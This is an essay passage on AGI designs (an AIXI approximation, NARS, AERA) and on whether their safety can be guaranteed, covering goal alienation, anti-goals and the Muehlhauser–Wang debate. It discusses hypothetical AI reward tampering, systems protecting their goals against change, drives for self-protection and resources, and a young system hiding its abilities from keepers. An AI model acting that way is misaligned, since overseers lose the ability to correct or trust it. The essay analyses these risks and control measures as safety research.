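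The agent considers only rules that predict the next bit of its input from at most the last $D$ bits, rather than all programs. Each rule is a tree that specifies how far back to look in each situation. At the end of every branch, the agent counts how often a 1 and a 0 have followed, and turns the counts into a probability with the Krichevsky–Trofimov formula. This formula also gives the expectation in NARS when $k=1$, but the agent uses it in many contexts at once. It then mixes the predictions of all the trees, giving smaller trees more weight. With $D=5$ there are already 458,330 trees, but context tree weighting (the CTW in the name) computes the exact mixture without listing them.

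Suppose such a predictor is given the 100 black ravens in the forest and then the 100 white ones on the island. In the tree that uses only the previous raven as context, white has followed white 99 times out of 99, so the tree gives the next white raven a probability of 0.995. A theorem about context trees limits the mixture's total loss on this sequence to about 20 bits, whereas the single count in NARS lost about 204. But the trees cannot represent a pattern that depends on bits more than $D$ back, such as a white raven at every prime-numbered sighting.

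The agent chooses actions by Monte Carlo tree search (the MC in the name). It simulates many possible futures in its own model, concentrating on the promising ones, and picks the action with the best average reward. The theorem about predictions doesn't extend to these choices. In training, the agent also took some actions at random, which exact AIXI never does.

Veness and colleagues tested their approximation of AIXI on small problems, including mazes, tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable bias. The agent started with no knowledge of the rules. It came close to the best possible score on most of these problems and generally did better than two rival methods. The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man where the player could see only part of the maze. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it didn't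 learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when catching them earns points.

Later approximations used other hypotheses. In 2022 Samuel Yang-Zhao and colleagues replaced the last few bits with logical features of the agent's history, and applied their agent to controlling a simulated epidemic. In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained neural networks on the output of randomly generated programs to see whether they would learn to predict roughly as Solomonoff's mixture does. Veness and David Silver, who had both worked on MC-AIXI-CTW, had by then helped develop a neural version of Q-learning that learned to play dozens of Atari games from screen images.

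### From ten runs to the next task

Unlike a theorem, which holds in every environment that satisfies its assumptions, an experimental score describes only the runs that produced it, and any wider conclusion is an induction. For example, ONA learned to use "stop" in seven out of ten games of Pong. If further runs resemble those ten, a standard 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 35% to 93%. That assumption is fairly safe here, because the experimenter controls both the program and the game. No similar calculation applies to other games, because nobody picked Pong at random from all the tasks that ONA might face.

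A single run can still refute a general claim. ONA's success with red and yellow shows that a system of this kind can do more than repeat what it has practised, and the result with the shop shelves shows that NARS cannot always manage its own attention.

None of these experiments gave the same problem to NARS, AERA and an approximation of AIXI, which a broader comparison would require. The conditioning tasks would be a good start because all three could probably attempt them. The reversal would also test whether setting old models aside, as AERA does, works better than pooling the evidence.

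Such comparisons would also need to give each system the same resources, which matters especially for designs based on AIKR. The comparisons with Q-learning gave each system the same number of steps, but not the same memory or computing time. A program that computes for a second before each move can look better than one that computes for a millisecond, even if the faster program would win with equal time. The designers' effort is also a resource. This effort includes dividing a cart's position into convenient ranges or searching for the best learning rate.

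Finally, nearly all these tasks are tiny. ONA usually had a handful of actions and a few kinds of observation. The largest input in the experiments, the 1,478 statements about a shop, overwhelmed NARS. The most capable general AI systems of late 2026 are large neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text and other data, and they are not based on NARS or AIXI.

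## Changing goals and what can be promised about safety

In nearly all of those experiments, the system had one goal that stayed the same. Wang designed NARS to handle many goals, derive new ones as it learns and forget old ones, so its designer can't predict what it will be trying to do in a year. He concludes that nobody can guarantee such a system will be safe.

### How NARS weighs its goals

A goal in NARS is a statement that the system tries to make true. Wang and Hammer (2015), in *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI*, explain that each goal has a desire-value, which consists of a frequency and a confidence, like the truth value of a belief. They imagine a state $D$ in which all the system's goals are satisfied. The desire-value of a statement $S$ is the truth value of "if $S$, then $D$":

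$$S\Rightarrow D\ \langle f,c\rangle.$$

Suppose the system believes that making $S$ true would have five consequences, four good for its goals and one bad. With $k=1$, the desire-value of $S$ is ⟨0.8, 0.83⟩. NARS never stores $D$ or specifies what it contains. Wang and Hammer introduce $D$ so that the rules for beliefs can also handle desires. If the system wants $C$ and believes that $A$ leads to $C$, deduction makes $A$ desirable too. If another goal gives the system a reason against $A$, revision combines that reason with the one for $A$.

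In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang explains that when NARS derives a new goal, it at first only adjusts the desire-value of the corresponding statement, and it commits to pursuing the goal only if that value is high enough. Otherwise, it might act on one goal and ruin a more important one. This can still happen, because the desire-value reflects only the goals that the system has had time to consider.

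Wang and Hammer argue that a general-purpose system seldom has a complete list of possible actions. Decision theory usually describes a choice as picking the best action from such a list. NARS instead considers possible means to a goal one at a time, finds some of them along the way, and may pursue none, one or several.

### The feeder in spring

Suppose NARS controls a robot in a nature reserve. The warden gives it the goal "the ravens survive the winter", with a desire-value of ⟨1, 0.9⟩, and NARS believes just as strongly that they will survive if the feeder is full. Some versions of NARS calculate a derived goal's desire-value by multiplying the two frequencies together and the two confidences together. "The feeder is full" then gets ⟨1, 0.81⟩, an expectation of about 0.9. If the threshold for action is 0.6, the robot starts filling the feeder.

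By spring the ravens have survived, and the original goal loses priority. But NARS keeps no permanent link between a derived goal and its parent, so the robot may go on filling the feeder. The seed now attracts rats, which eat the ravens' eggs. The warden adds the goal "the eggs hatch", again with ⟨1, 0.9⟩, and the robot gradually learns that eggs don't hatch when the feeder is full.

While the robot's confidence in this new belief is only 0.5, the eggs give it a reason of ⟨0, 0.45⟩ against filling the feeder. Pooling this with the old reason gives ⟨0.84, 0.84⟩ and an expectation of 0.78, so the robot keeps filling it. It doesn't stop until its confidence in the new belief reaches about 0.81, and by then the ravens have lost some eggs as a result. Nothing has malfunctioned, and each step was valid in Wang's sense.

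Wang calls this process goal alienation. It begins with what the psychologist Gordon Allport in 1937 called functional autonomy, in which something people first did as a means becomes an end in itself. Wang argues that a system short of resources can't keep track of where all its goals came from, and that an old means may become useful again, as a full feeder will be next winter. He also credits goal alienation with much that people admire in one another, such as playing music for its own sake. A designer could let NARS derive only goals that provably fit the original ones, but Wang thinks the result would be as unintelligent as an ordinary program.

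AIXI can't keep pursuing a means in this way after it stops serving its purpose, because AIXI makes every new plan to maximize the same external reward signal. If the warden rewarded the agent for every living raven, the agent would stop filling the feeder as soon as it expected more seed to reduce the number of ravens.

Wang and Hammer object that a general-purpose system has conflicting goals that may have no common measure, and that using a single reward function only assumes they have one. NARS also compares its goals on one scale, but it works out their values as it runs instead of receiving them from a designer. Keeping the reward function fixed doesn't make AIXI safe. AIXI maximises the reward, not the number of ravens, so if it could get more reward by tampering with the device that counts them, its formula would select tampering.

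### A paradox about avoiding harm

People often want a system to avoid something, and until recently NAL had no clear way to express this. The usual convention turns "avoid being hurt" into the goal "not being hurt". In *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, published in July 2026, Bowen Xu of Temple University shows that this convention can make a system do the thing that hurts it.

Xu's example has a light and a button. The system believes the following:

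- Pressing the button while the light is on leads to being hurt, ⟨0.7, 0.99⟩.
- Pressing the button, in general, leads to not being hurt, ⟨0.9, 0.99⟩.

A sensible system would leave the button alone, especially when the light is on. But the second belief makes pressing look like a good way to achieve "not being hurt", so the system presses even when the light is off and nothing threatens it. When the light comes on, the first belief gives it a reason not to press, but that reason has a frequency of only 0.7, against 0.9 for the reason to press, so the system may press then too.

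The trouble is that most actions are usually followed by not being hurt, simply because being hurt is rare. By the same reasoning, the system would have grounds for whistling. Xu traces the paradox to two meanings of "not $G$" as a goal:

$$(\neg G)\Rightarrow D\qquad\text{and}\qquad G\Rightarrow\neg D.$$

On the first reading, the absence of $G$ is a goal, so whatever produces that absence becomes desirable. On the second, $G$ leads away from the desired state $D$, which is a reason to avoid causing $G$ but not to do anything else. NAL could not express the second reading because $D$ is only an imaginary summary, and nobody had defined its opposite.

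Xu defines that opposite and introduces anti-goals, which are events to avoid. If $A$ leads to an anti-goal $C$, then $A$ becomes an anti-goal too. An anti-goal is equivalent to a goal with the positive and negative evidence swapped, so wanting something with ⟨0.3, 0.5⟩ is the same as wanting to avoid it with ⟨0.7, 0.5⟩.

These rules resolve the original example. If being hurt is an anti-goal of ⟨1, 0.99⟩ and the light is certainly on (⟨1, 0.99⟩), pressing becomes an anti-goal of about ⟨0.7, 0.48⟩. Its expectation as a goal is then about 0.4, which is too low for the system to act on. The general belief about pressing no longer matters, because "not being hurt" is not a goal.

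Sometimes, though, avoiding harm requires action. Xu adds a mental operation called "prevent", which turns an anti-goal into the goal of preventing it. To learn that an action prevents something, the system needs to compare what happens with and without the action. If a machine overheats without a fan and stays cool with one, the system can infer that the fan prevents overheating.

Xu tested the rules with a minimal program in four situations. The program pressed or did not press at random for 80 cycles, then acted on its own conclusions for 80 more.

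| When the light is on | Instruction | What the program did |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing brings food | get food | pressed |
| Pressing causes hurt | avoid hurt | did not press |
| Hurt follows unless the program presses | avoid hurt | pressed |
| Food follows unless the program presses | get food | did not press |

The program made the right choice each time, but these tests are much simpler than the paradox. The beliefs in each worked case have a frequency of 1, so no general belief competes with a more specific one. The program also learned what causes harm by being harmed during the random phase. That is acceptable in a simulation, but it would not be acceptable for every kind of harm.

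Xu contrasts NARS with reinforcement learning, where an agent with only bad options normally takes the least bad one. NARS can instead do nothing when it lacks enough reason to act. That seems a good default for a system near a dangerous button, but a worse one for a car approaching a pedestrian, where doing nothing means failing to brake.

### Muehlhauser and Wang

In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, Muehlhauser and Wang (2012) discussed whether anyone could guarantee the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Luke Muehlhauser was then executive director of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied AGI safety. He wanted humanity to speed up research on AGI safety and slow down research on AGI capabilities, so that the first superhuman system would be safe. Wang agreed that safety was important but thought this plan was wrong.

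Wang gave several reasons why a carefully designed set of goals could not make a system safe. The goals an adaptive system actually pursues depend on its experience, which no designer can fully control. People also don't agree on what its goals should be. Even if they agreed and the goals never changed, the system could still do damage out of ignorance in a new situation. The robot in the reserve had this last problem, because it knew nothing about rats when it began filling the feeder.

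Wang added that building a system on logic or probability theory would not help. Theorems can be proved within those theories, but "this system will do no harm" is a claim about the world, which evidence can support but never prove. He thought safety would have to come mainly from education, and compared the demand for a safe design to a rule that parents may only have babies who will never become criminals. He expected researchers to learn how to educate AGI by working with "baby AGIs", so he saw no way to solve the safety problem before building them.

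Wang also said that Muehlhauser's conclusions applied to systems like AIXI, which he did not consider intelligent. Muehlhauser answered that his own definition covered any system that uses resources efficiently to achieve goals, whether or not it satisfied AIKR. That seems a sufficient reply, since a machine could be powerful enough to be dangerous whether or not Wang would call it intelligent.

### Would a capable system protect its goals?

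Muehlhauser accepted that a system's subgoals would change with experience, but argued, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that an advanced system would have reason to preserve its final goals. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps that goal, so it has a reason to prevent changes to it. People could then predict what the system would aim at, even if they couldn't predict its methods. Muehlhauser gave the example of a superintelligent machine that would very probably play through *Super Mario Bros.* within 30 minutes if that were its only final goal.

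The argument assumes that an agent can tell its final goals from the means to them, and can foresee the effects of changing its goals. NARS often can't do either. The warden's goal about the winter competes for attention with the goals derived from it, and the design gives it no permanent advantage. NARS could derive the goal "keep my present goals", but that goal could fade like any other derived goal.

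Bostrom's argument might still apply to a more capable version of NARS. Suppose the robot forgot about the feeder one winter, many ravens died, and the robot could work out why. It would have evidence that losing a goal leads to bad results by its present standards, and so a reason to protect its goals. Better reasoning could therefore make NARS more like the agent Muehlhauser described, though nobody has shown that it would.

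The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any advanced system would develop drives to protect itself and acquire resources, whatever goals it started with. In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, Wang (2012) finds this very likely, but replies that such a system need not follow these drives at all costs, because it has other goals to consider. Most people have some goals that would be dangerous if unchecked. Wang proposes to prevent such goals from becoming dominant rather than from forming. But in NARS, which goals become dominant depends on the system's experience, so this proposal also relies on education.

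Both views leave a safety risk. A mistake in the original goals may become permanent if Muehlhauser is right, while on Wang's view even well-chosen goals may stop governing what the system does.

### Does safety research have to wait?

Muehlhauser's other main reply was that much safety research doesn't depend on knowing how to build AGI. For example, nobody can tell a machine to do what people want without knowing what people want, and philosophers and computer scientists can work on that question now. Wang thought that researchers who didn't know how AGI worked were very unlikely to find out how to make it safe.

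Xu's paradox gives some support to both of them. People don't need to know anything about NAL to agree that a machine should avoid hurting anyone. But entering that instruction in the usual way would have created a goal with unintended effects, and only someone who knew the logic could have found the mistake.

They also disagreed about slowing down AGI research. Wang had written that only more research on all related topics could make AGI safer. Muehlhauser asked whether that was true of every subject, including research on making the H5N1 bird flu virus deadlier to humans. Wang answered that nobody had the evidence to ask AGI researchers to slow down. That doesn't quite answer the question, since uncertainty about a danger can also be a reason for caution. After two weeks, they ended the exchange without agreement.

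### Raising a young system

*A General Theory of Intelligence* describes how developers might educate NARS. It would start with fixed core software, a set of operations it can carry out, and perhaps some initial goals and beliefs like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Next, a teacher would choose its experiences, or it would interact only with a tutor. When it seemed mature enough, its developers would release it to learn on its own.

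Good behaviour during education is evidence about later behaviour, but does not guarantee it, because a system may meet new conditions after release. Similarly, seeing a hundred black ravens in a forest does not guarantee that the ravens on an island will be black. A robot that learned its habits in winter may behave perfectly until its first spring, when those habits may no longer suit the conditions.

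In *Safe Baby AGI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) repeat that mathematics cannot guarantee the safety of a fallible system in an unpredictable world. They expect the first AGI to begin in a fairly harmless, babylike state, without the skill to charm its keepers or hide its abilities. Developers should notice if it starts to improve itself radically or acquire dangerous skills, and should let it develop only as far as they are comfortable with. A more advanced system might also see people as partners, or decide that attacking them is too risky.

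These things might happen, but the paper offers little evidence that they would. The assumption that a system begins harmless is also hard to reconcile with Wang's own account of education, in which developers can copy an educated system's memory into another system, so that only the first has to go through the early stages.

Wang, Li and Hammer (2018), in *Self in NARS, an AGI System*, set no limit on how far experience may change the system's idea of itself, which may become unrecognisable over a lifetime. They advise people who use NARS for practical work to limit its behaviour by controlling its experience rather than by giving it a special design.

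Bas Steunebrink, who worked on AERA, proposed a different safeguard. A Future of Life Institute profile, *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, reports his worry that a proof about a specified environment may not apply when something unforeseen happens. In slides from a talk, Steunebrink (2017) recommends that a system change itself only through small, tentative additions. The system would rate each change over time and be able to undo it, relying on the change's track record instead of a proof. This would help the robot drop a bad rule about the feeder quickly, but it would not recover the eggs already lost.

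### What could still be proved

Wang makes a strong case that no proof can show that everything an adaptive system does will turn out well. Other useful claims about the system may still be provable. NARS is a computer program, and a claim about what a program does with every possible input can be a theorem.

Some properties of this kind follow directly from the design, such as the system's fixed memory capacity and the upper limit on the confidence of a single induction. Wang, Li and Hammer explain that NARS cannot modify its code for comparing beliefs and dividing its time. Experience therefore cannot remove a property that depends only on that code.

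None of these properties prevents harm by itself, but the same approach can apply to actions. Suppose a separate controller operates the robot's seed dispenser. It records the amount $m$ that it has released today, starting from zero, and carries out a request for a further amount $a$ only if

$$m+a\le 1\text{ kg}.$$

The total is within the limit at the start of the day, and no permitted request can raise it above the limit. So the dispenser never releases more than a kilogram a day, whatever goals NARS derives and however strongly it desires them. The proof doesn't depend on any facts about ravens or rats, or on what is in the system's memory.

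The theorem assumes that the scale is accurate and that NARS can't reprogram the controller, and it covers only this dispenser. According to Wang, Li and Hammer, users or NARS itself can connect new operations while the system is running, so the robot might gain a wheelbarrow. A designer who wanted to limit the total seed the robot delivers would have to restrict such additions or put them under the same controller. People would still have to judge what limit is safe, because half a kilogram might be enough to attract rats, while the ravens might need two kilograms in a hard winter.

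A similar proof about what NARS has learned would be much harder than a proof about limits on its actions. A teacher might give NARS a great deal of evidence that disturbing nests is bad, but later evidence can outweigh it, and NARS can forget it for lack of space. NARS also has a mental operation for doubting its own beliefs, which lowers their confidence.

Wang told Muehlhauser that if a system's goals, knowledge, resources and other relevant factors were all fixed, people might be able to guarantee its safety, but it would not be intelligent. The controller is a compromise that fixes one limit and leaves the system free to learn everything else.

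Stronger assumptions can also support stronger theorems. *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* presents an algorithm and shows that, given four assumptions, it becomes benign and as intelligent as a human in the limit. The agent tries to earn reward only within the current episode, while a human operator is in a room with it. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode. By then its rewards are settled, so it has nothing to gain from power outside the room.

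No computer could run this agent, and we can infer little about its early behaviour from a result about the limit. Wang could add that the assumptions might fail in a real building. But the theorem shows that people can prove something about the safety of a very capable learner if they state their assumptions.

### A reason not to build it?

Some readers of the dialogue thought Wang had argued against his own research. One of them, called Jack in the replies, accepted for the sake of argument that making AGI safe is like educating a child, with even less certainty about the outcome. But people are bad at educating children, he wrote, and an AGI would lack the ordinary drives and physical limits that make people fairly predictable. If so, Wang had given a reason not to spend more on safety research, but no reason to keep funding capabilities research.

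Other readers replied that most children grow up to be ordinary people, not tyrants. Someone then asked how dangerous an ordinary person would be with superhuman power. Another reader pointed out that developers can monitor an AI's thoughts, copy the designs that turn out well and raise a system in a virtual world, none of which parents can do. These are real advantages, but they depend on the developers understanding what they see and on the virtual world being enough like the real one.

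Wang argues in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that AI, like most other technology, is neither certain to help nor certain to harm. He thinks researchers should keep ethics in mind at every stage, but he says that abandoning the work because it might go wrong "is not how an intelligent species deals with uncertain situations".

Wang is right that the lack of a guarantee isn't enough to rule something out. Nobody can guarantee that a new medicine is safe, but researchers first give it to a few volunteers, so that a bad result harms only a few people and protects everyone else. Wang's plan to learn about education from baby AGIs works in the same way if the early mistakes are small enough for people to survive and correct, as they would be with a robot that fills a bird feeder. It doesn't justify putting an adaptive system in charge of something irreplaceable.

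Bieger and colleagues advise letting a system develop only as far as its developers are comfortable with, which implies that development might have to stop. They don't say what observation should lead developers to stop, or who would decide if the developers disagreed.
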